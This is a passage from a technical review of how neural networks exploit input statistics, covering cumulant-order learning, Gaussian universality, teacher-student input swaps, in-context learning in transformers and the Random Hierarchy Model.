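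Their simplest example is a single neuron that separates two classes, which form two rectangles in a plane, with Gaussian noise in all other coordinates. While the weights are small, one can expand the gradient in powers of the weights. The lowest-order term depends only on the difference between the class means, so the weights first turn in that direction. The next term adds the covariance and rotates the weights towards Fisher's linear discriminant, the standard classifier based on means and covariances. Fourth-order cumulants then move the boundary towards the one that separates the classes perfectly. The boundary is a straight line throughout, so the neuron uses more of the statistics without computing a more complicated function.

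Experiments with deep networks used imitations, or clones, of CIFAR-10 for training and the real images for testing. For about the first 50 steps, or roughly an eighth of one pass through the data, a ResNet-18 trained on one Gaussian per class, with the correct mean and covariance, was as accurate as one trained on the real images. The match lasted about 1,000 steps with images from generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, and about 2,000 with more realistic images from a diffusion model. A vision transformer and several other networks showed the same pattern. So did a ResNet-18 with pre-trained weights, which means that random starting weights are not the only cause.

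The experiment is stronger evidence that networks begin with means and covariances than that they later proceed one order at a time. No distribution has nonzero cumulants up to the third or fourth order and zero cumulants beyond, so one cannot build a clone that includes only the cumulants up to that order. The generated images probably also had incorrect third- and fourth-order cumulants, yet networks trained on them continued to match those trained on the original images long after networks trained on the Gaussian clone had stopped doing so. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of each cumulant matters at that stage.

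In their Fourier study, Ricci and colleagues tested the order in another way. They trained a two-layer network to distinguish photographs of cotton from photographs of lace, then tested it on ordinary images and on images whose phases they had swapped between the classes. At first, the network did about equally well on both test sets, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later, its performance on the swapped images got worse, which shows that it had begun to use the phases. They also cite work that found a similar progression from simple to complex statistics in language models trained to predict the next token.

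### How an easy direction can speed up a hard one

If higher-order statistics always cost $d^3$ examples, networks should spend a long time on the covariance before they make any further progress. On CIFAR-10, however, the test loss falls smoothly. Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, offer an explanation. In their main theorems, one class is isotropic Gaussian noise and the other is

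$$x=\sqrt{\beta_u}\,\lambda u+S\big(\sqrt{\beta_v}\,\nu v+z\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is Gaussian and $\nu=\pm1$. The direction $u$ has extra variance and is easy to find. As in the ICA model, the direction $v$ is hard to find if $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are independent. Bardone and Goldt then let the two hidden variables depend on each other, for example by making $\nu$ the sign of $\lambda$.

Let $\alpha_u$ and $\alpha_v$ be the overlaps of a neuron's weights with the two directions. Leaving out smaller terms, they change early in training at the rates

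$$\dot\alpha_u=2c_{20}\alpha_u+c_{11}\alpha_v,\qquad \dot\alpha_v=c_{11}\alpha_u+4c_{04}\alpha_v^3.$$

The coefficient $c_{11}$ is zero if $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are independent. In 10,000 dimensions, both overlaps start at about 0.01, so the cubic term is about $10^{-6}$ while $\alpha_u$ is about $10^{-2}$. Even a weak correlation between $\lambda$ and $\nu$ therefore greatly speeds up the search for $v$. Bardone and Goldt prove that a single neuron then finds both directions from about $d\log^2d$ examples if $\alpha_u$ and $\alpha_v$ start with the same sign, which happens in half of all runs. Making $u$ and $v$ overlap does not help if $\lambda$ and $\nu$ stay independent.

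The correlation between the hidden variables partly reveals $v$ in the covariance. In Bardone and Goldt's simulation ($\beta_u=5$, $\beta_v=10$ and $\nu$ equal to the sign of $\lambda$), the direction of largest variance in the second class has a cosine similarity with $v$ of 0.29, compared with about 0.09 for a random direction in the same 128 dimensions. To see whether the network used more than the covariance, they also tested it on Gaussian inputs with the same covariance. When the hidden variables were correlated, its performance on these inputs matched its performance on the original ones for only about 10,000 steps, compared with at least a million when the variables were independent. The covariance therefore provides a starting point, and the network begins to use non-Gaussian information much sooner than it does with independent variables.

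The low-frequency waves in photographs have much larger amplitudes than the high-frequency ones, which may be another advantage. In the model of Ricci and colleagues, the two classes have the same covariance and differ only in the phase of one wave. If all waves are equally strong, online SGD provably needs about $N^3$ examples for $N$ pixels. For any variance, the signal in the loss is proportional to $\lambda^2\alpha^4$, where $\lambda$ now stands for the variance of the informative wave and $\alpha$ for the neuron's overlap with it. With 10,000 pixels, $\alpha^4$ starts at about $10^{-8}$. A variance of 100 raises the signal to $10^{-4}$, which is as large as $\alpha^2$, so the problem behaves as if its information exponent were 2 instead of 4.

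From this calculation, Ricci and colleagues conjecture that a number of examples roughly proportional to $N$ is enough. They did not prove it, because they could not calculate the effect of random fluctuations during training. In experiments on cotton and lace, learning started much later when they set all amplitudes to 1. When they gave both classes the amplitudes of one class, so that only the phases differed, the network learned much sooner. The strong waves therefore helped even when their amplitudes contained no information about the label. Flattening the amplitudes also delayed learning in a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. In the calculation, however, strong waves help only if the informative phase belongs to one of them.

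### When Gaussian models predict the test error

Although higher-order statistics shape the features that networks learn, theories that replace realistic inputs with Gaussian ones often predict the test error accurately. Researchers call this Gaussian universality or Gaussian equivalence. According to Refinetti and colleagues, it has helped characterise random-feature methods and kernel regression, as well as two-layer networks and autoencoders on realistic synthetic data.

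For a linear model with squared loss, the reason is simple:

$$\mathbb{E}(y-w\cdot x)^2=\mathbb{E}y^2-2\,w\cdot\mathbb{E}[yx]+w^{\top}\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]\,w.$$

This expression does not depend on third or higher moments of the inputs. Ingrosso and Goldt point out that the training dynamics of deep linear networks do not depend on them either, so these networks can learn features, but only from covariances.

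In a nonlinear network with random hidden weights, each neuron's input $w\cdot x$ is a sum of many small contributions. If distant pixels are nearly independent, the central limit theorem makes this sum approximately Gaussian, even when the pixels are not. Training can undo this. For independent $\pm1$ pixels and weights of any length, the excess kurtosis of $w\cdot x$ is exactly

$$-2\,\frac{\sum_iw_i^4}{\big(\sum_iw_i^2\big)^2}=-2\,\mathrm{IPR}(w).$$

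A neuron's input becomes less Gaussian as the neuron becomes more localised. With 400 pixels, the input's excess kurtosis is about $-0.015$ for random Gaussian weights, $-0.2$ for ten equal nonzero weights, and $-2$ for a single pixel.

Ingrosso and Goldt observed this in a network with eight hidden neurons and 400-pixel inputs. The Gaussian theory predicted the test error accurately at first, but became inaccurate when the receptive fields localised. At the same time, the excess kurtosis of the neurons' inputs fell below zero. The network was trained with squared loss, which therefore guarantees Gaussian behaviour only for linear models. Switching to cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, did not change the main results on localisation.

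The theory can fail even when there is no localisation and no hidden layer. In the rectangle example, the Gaussian prediction held early in training but became wrong as the single neuron's weights turned towards the non-Gaussian coordinates that separate the classes. Universality is therefore most reliable when the features are fixed. In networks that learn features, it may describe only the early part of training.

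Even then, the Gaussian model may need several components. Refinetti and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and trained a small convolutional network on either one Gaussian per group or one per original class. Both networks matched one trained on real images until the same step, so using more Gaussians did not delay the point at which higher-order statistics began to matter. But by the end of training, the network trained on ten Gaussians was more accurate on real images than the one trained on two.

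## What the inputs decide and what the architecture decides

A convolutional network has small local filters built in, while a fully connected network can develop similar filters if its input images have sharp edges. The same feature can therefore come from the architecture or from the inputs, and an experiment that changes only one cannot show how much its result depends on the other. In the simplest factorial design that changes both, researchers train two architectures on each of two input distributions, with the same labelling rule and optimiser, and compare the four results.

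If $a_{ij}$ is the accuracy of network $i$ on input distribution $j$, the interaction is

$$(a_{11}-a_{12})-(a_{21}-a_{22}).$$

When the interaction is zero, changing the inputs lowers both networks' accuracy by the same number of percentage points. The effects of inputs and architecture are then additive, so one can state the effect of the inputs without naming the network.

Whether inputs and architecture interact can depend on the scale used to measure error. Suppose new inputs raise one network's error from 10% to 20% and another's from 2% to 4%. The interaction is 8 percentage points, but on a logarithmic scale it is zero, because both errors double. An interaction is more convincing if it appears on both scales, or if a change of inputs helps one network but not the other.

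### Trained and fixed features on the same inputs

The parity simulations of Shi and colleagues come close to this design. All three methods in the table start from the same two-layer network, but only the first trains the hidden weights.

| Test accuracy, parity labels | Structured inputs | Uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 100.0% | 52.0% |
| Neural tangent kernel | 86.4% | about 50% |
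| Random features | 76.0% | about 50% |

Training the hidden weights improves on random features by 24 points when the inputs are structured, but by almost nothing when they are uniform. Feature learning helps only when the inputs make the features learnable. On uniform inputs, the trained network still fitted every training label, so it must have memorised them.

With a simpler labelling rule, the interaction largely disappeared. Shi and colleagues labelled an image $+1$ if it contained at least 20 of 30 relevant patterns. Each relevant pattern appeared with probability 2/3 in the structured version and 1/2 in the unstructured version. The trained network scored 100% on both versions, and the fixed-feature methods did about the same or slightly worse without the structure.

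High accuracy may be easy to reach here. Unless the researchers rebalanced the classes, only about 5% of the unstructured images would have label $+1$, so always answering $-1$ would score 95%. But the network did learn the useful feature, since its best hidden neuron had a cosine similarity of 0.965 with the sum of the relevant patterns, compared with 0.253 for parity on uniform inputs. So whether inputs and learning method interact also depends on the labelling rule.

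### Swapping the inputs under one network

Real images are harder to manipulate, because noise has no correct label. Shi and colleagues addressed this by training a teacher network on labelled images. The teacher then labelled an equal mixture of those images and inputs from another source, and a student network learned from the mixture. Because the teacher labelled both parts, a difference in the student's accuracy between them should come from the inputs.

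The students for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) were narrow versions of ResNet-18, with nine and eight filters respectively in the first block instead of the usual 64. On CIFAR-10 images, the student did about as well as one trained on the original data. It learned the Gaussian inputs more slowly and less accurately, and the pattern was similar for other proportions of Gaussian inputs. Results on SVHN were similar. When photographs from Tiny ImageNet replaced the Gaussian noise, the student was more accurate on them than on the noise but less accurate than on the original images.

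A fully connected student with nine hidden neurons showed little difference between MNIST's handwritten digits and noise, while one with 50 showed a larger difference. The effect of the inputs thus grew with the network's width, though the only evidence is training curves for two widths.

Overfitting could explain the effect of width. Digit images have 784 pixels, but Cornacchia and Massoulié cite estimates that they vary in only about 15 dimensions, whereas Gaussian noise varies in all 784. Increasing the number of neurons from 9 to 50 raises the number of hidden weights from about 7,000 to 39,000. On noise, each of these weights can affect the output independently, so the larger student has more ways to fit the training labels that don't generalize.

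### Whether the labels were equally difficult

The comparison is fair only if the teacher's labels are about as hard to learn on noise as on images. Shi and colleagues found that a powerful teacher behaved entirely differently on the two, so they limited its size. A network's test loss typically falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows, and they chose the size at the first minimum. A larger teacher would gain little accuracy and vary more with the training sample. The chosen teachers had nine hidden neurons for MNIST, and were ResNets with five filters in the first block for CIFAR-10 and two for SVHN.

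As a further precaution, they trained the teacher with a penalty that encouraged confident answers on the injected inputs and equal use of all the classes. They also replaced the images' original labels with the teacher's, so that a single rule determined the labels for the whole mixture.

To check the method, they trained students of many sizes on Gaussian inputs with labels from the nine-neuron MNIST teacher. The loss reached its first minimum at roughly the same student size as on the digits, and at larger sizes when the teacher had 50 or 500 neurons. This suggests that the teacher's size controls how difficult the labels are. But they report the check only for MNIST, where the inputs mattered least, and not for CIFAR-10 or SVHN.

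Even a teacher of the right size can be easier to imitate on images than on Gaussian noise. The teacher learned to separate images of different classes, so most images probably lie far from its decision boundaries, and a student that copies it only roughly can still reproduce their labels. Gaussian noise may lie closer to the boundaries, where small errors change the label. The penalty for unconfident answers reduces this problem but may not remove it. A better test would compare only images and noise on which the teacher is equally confident.

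The experiment also cannot show how much of the gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the architecture. A ResNet applies the same local filters across the image, which helps with photographs but not with noise whose pixels are independent. If fully connected students had the same gap, photographs would be easier inputs in general, whereas a much smaller gap would mean that the convolutional architecture causes most of the ResNet's gap. The MNIST students were fully connected, but their dataset was different too, so comparing them with the CIFAR-10 students doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

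### Data that bring out in-context learning

Language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning, while relying on what training has stored in the weights is called in-weights learning. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) varied both the data and the architecture to find out where in-context learning comes from. The study compared transformers, whose attention layers let each position draw directly on earlier ones, with recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry forward a summary of what they have read.

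Each training sequence contained eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and a ninth character for the network to label. In the standard setup, each class of characters kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the class of the final character appeared three times among the eight examples, as did one other class, so the network could either copy the label from a matching example or use the label it had learned for that class. The remaining sequences used characters drawn at random from 1,600 classes, so the final character had a match among the examples only about 0.5% of the time, and copying almost never worked.

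To test in-context learning, the researchers used characters from two classes that were absent from training, and randomly labelled one class 0 and the other 1 in each sequence. Memorised labels therefore didn't help, and guessing would score 50%. Transformers did better when more of the training sequences were bursty. Raising the number of training classes from 100 to 1,600 also helped, probably because each class then appeared a sixteenth as often and was harder to memorise. Transformers needed both bursty sequences and many classes. Variation within each class helped too, because it hindered memorisation more than copying.

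These changes usually made in-weights learning worse. The two abilities coexisted when class frequencies followed Zipf's law with 12,800 classes. The ten most common classes then make up about 29% of the data, enough for the network to memorise them, while copying still helps with the many rare classes. Rare classes can slow gradient descent and lower accuracy, but they were useful here because the network could not rely on remembering them.

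Recurrent networks with the same depth, hidden size and number of parameters as the transformers never scored above chance on the in-context test, even after an extensive search over training settings. Chan and colleagues conclude that both data and architecture matter, and the results suggest that the two interact. However, they trained the recurrent networks only on data with 1,600 classes and 90% bursty sequences. We have to assume that these networks would also have failed on less favourable data, which is plausible but untested.

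Later results show that recurrent networks can learn in context. In *Is attention required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) trained thirteen architectures on three tasks, such as recalling which value a sequence had paired with a given key. Every sequence contained a new problem, so the networks could not memorise answers. In the easiest version of each task, all thirteen learned in context, including the recurrent networks. Differences became clearer as the tasks got harder, and some recurrent networks did well only with a few lucky combinations of settings. The effect of architecture thus depends on the difficulty of the task, and the failure that Chan and colleagues observed may depend on their task or on the networks being able to memorise answers.

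### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained models for up to 50 million steps and found that in-context learning peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. This happened even when every training sequence was bursty and copying would always have given the right answer.

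The data affected how long in-context learning lasted. With 256,000 images in total, training on 12,800 classes of 20 images gave a higher peak and a slower decline than training on 1,600 classes of 160 images. Zipf frequencies with an exponent of 1 delayed the peak and slowed the decline, but with an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared. Making the transformer deeper had no consistent effect, and the rate of decline was similar at all depths. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline.

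Training time therefore matters too. The same transformer on the same data appears to learn in context at 500,000 steps and may have lost the ability by 50 million. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that a hybrid strategy, which uses both the weights and the context, eventually replaces in-context learning. The two strategies compete, but they also share parts of the network, and in-context learning emerged quickly only because the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time. The paper also describes a setup in which in-context learning persists.

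### A hierarchy that matches a deep network

The Random Hierarchy Model, which Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a data model designed to favour deep networks. It generates an input from its label in $L$ steps. Each step replaces every symbol with a group of $s$ new symbols, chosen at random from $m$ possible groups for that symbol, so the final input has $d=s^L$ symbols. No group can come from two different symbols, so the input always determines the label.

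A small example has $s=2$, $m=2$ and $L=2$. The labels are A, B and C, the hidden symbols are p, q and r, and the input consists of digits.

| Label | Becomes | Hidden symbol | Becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pq or rp | p | 12 or 31 |
| B | pr or qq | q | 23 or 11 |
| C | qp or rr | r | 32 or 21 |

Label A can become the hidden symbols pq, which can then become either 1223 or 3111. These two inputs differ in all four positions. The pairs 12 and 31 are synonyms because both stand for p. No weighted sum of separate scores for the two digits can single out p. It would have to give 12 and 31 higher totals than 11 and 32, but both sets contain the same digits in the same positions, so their combined totals are equal.

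A learner can find the synonyms from the labels alone. Half of the inputs that start with 12 have label A and half have label B, and the same is true of inputs that start with 31. Inputs that start with 23 or 11 are split between B and C. The learner can therefore recover p, q and r by grouping pairs with the same label frequencies, even though it is never shown p, q and r during training. It can then replace each pair with its group and learn the six combinations that determine the label.

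*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cagnetta and colleagues used experiments and heuristic arguments to estimate that a deep network needs about $m^L$ examples and a shallow one about $m^{s^L}$. The table gives these estimates for $s=2$ and $m=4$, ignoring constants.

| Levels $L$ | Input length | Deep network | Shallow network |
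|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4.3 billion |

Adding a fourth level multiplies the number of examples needed by 4 for the deep network and by 65,536 for the shallow one. Because these factors differ, the interaction between the number of levels and the architecture remains on a logarithmic scale.

### What the proof covers

Ren and colleagues prove the estimate for the deep network, up to smaller factors. Their convolutional network has one layer per level of the hierarchy, and each layer takes groups of exactly $s$ symbols as input. They first train the layer next to the input to predict the label from the first group alone. Its predicted label probabilities become the new code for the group, and synonyms get nearly the same code. They then train the next layer in the same way on the new codes, and so on up to the label.

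Each layer applies a fixed random transformation that makes the codes of different groups nearly perpendicular, and trains only a linear map on the output. Training each layer is therefore an ordinary regression with a single best solution. The network still learns features, because each layer's input is the codes that the previous layer learned from the data.

A rough calculation explains the $m^L$. For random rules, the label probabilities of two groups that are not synonyms differ by about $m^{-L/2}$ at the lowest level. Estimating probabilities from $n$ examples leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt n$, so the learner needs about $m^L$ examples of each group to detect the difference. If each level has $V$ symbols, there are $Vm$ groups, which raises the total to about $Vm^{L+1}$. For $V=8$, $m=4$ and $L=4$, that is 8,192 examples, compared with 256 for $m^L$ alone, but still far below the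 estimate for a shallow network.

The proof requires the label to correlate with the individual groups. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and two hidden symbols, p and q, and that A becomes pp or qq while B becomes pq or qp. The first hidden symbol is p half the time for either label, so the first group contains no information about the label. This is a form of parity, and the layerwise method fails on it even though the architecture matches the hierarchy. Ren and colleagues show that random rules satisfy their condition with high probability if $m$, $V$ and $s$ grow roughly as $\log d$ and the first symbol of each group stays uniformly distributed.

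The network's design also helps considerably. The researchers set the group size to the true $s$, and because the layers share their weights across positions, what they learn from the first group applies to all the others. The proof therefore does not show that an ordinary deep network would learn the hierarchy. It also does not show that shallow networks fail, a claim that still rests on the earlier heuristic and experiments.

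*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) uses a similar layer-by-layer strategy for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. While one layer trains, the untrained layers above it pass their input on unchanged. Training each layer then amounts to fitting a linear classifier on random features of what the previous layers have learned.

Some correlated inputs do not require a deep network. In the clustered model of Cornacchia and Massoulié, two layers are enough because a single neuron can recover a hidden variable by adding up its noisy copies. Addition is not enough in the hierarchy, because the meaning of a digit there depends on its neighbour.

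### Which effects are additive

The table classifies the comparisons by whether the effect of the inputs changed with the network or learning method.

| Inputs compared | Networks or methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Structured or uniform patterns, parity labels | Trained or fixed features | Interaction |
| Structured or unstructured patterns, label $+1$ for at least 20 of 30 relevant patterns | Trained or fixed features | Roughly additive |
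| Digits or Gaussian noise | 9 or 50 hidden neurons | Interaction, from two widths |
| CIFAR-10 images or Gaussian noise | Narrow ResNet-18 only | Cannot tell |
| Few or many bursty sequences and classes | Transformer or recurrent network | Probable interaction, grid incomplete |
| Fewer or more levels of hierarchy | Deep or shallow network | Interaction, proved only for the deep network |

The effects are roughly additive only in the case where removing the structure made little difference to any method. Optimisers can also interact with the inputs. For example, SGD performed about as well as Adam on balanced image classes but worse on unbalanced ones.

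Researchers could train a shallow fully connected network and a deep convolutional one on both hierarchical and clustered inputs, with the same number of hidden variables and the same rule for turning them into labels. The theory predicts that the shallow network will do well on the clusters and badly on the hierarchy. It makes no prediction for the deep network on clusters, and the outcome could depend on where the copies are. If they are scattered across the input, filters that read neighbouring coordinates would have no obvious advantage.
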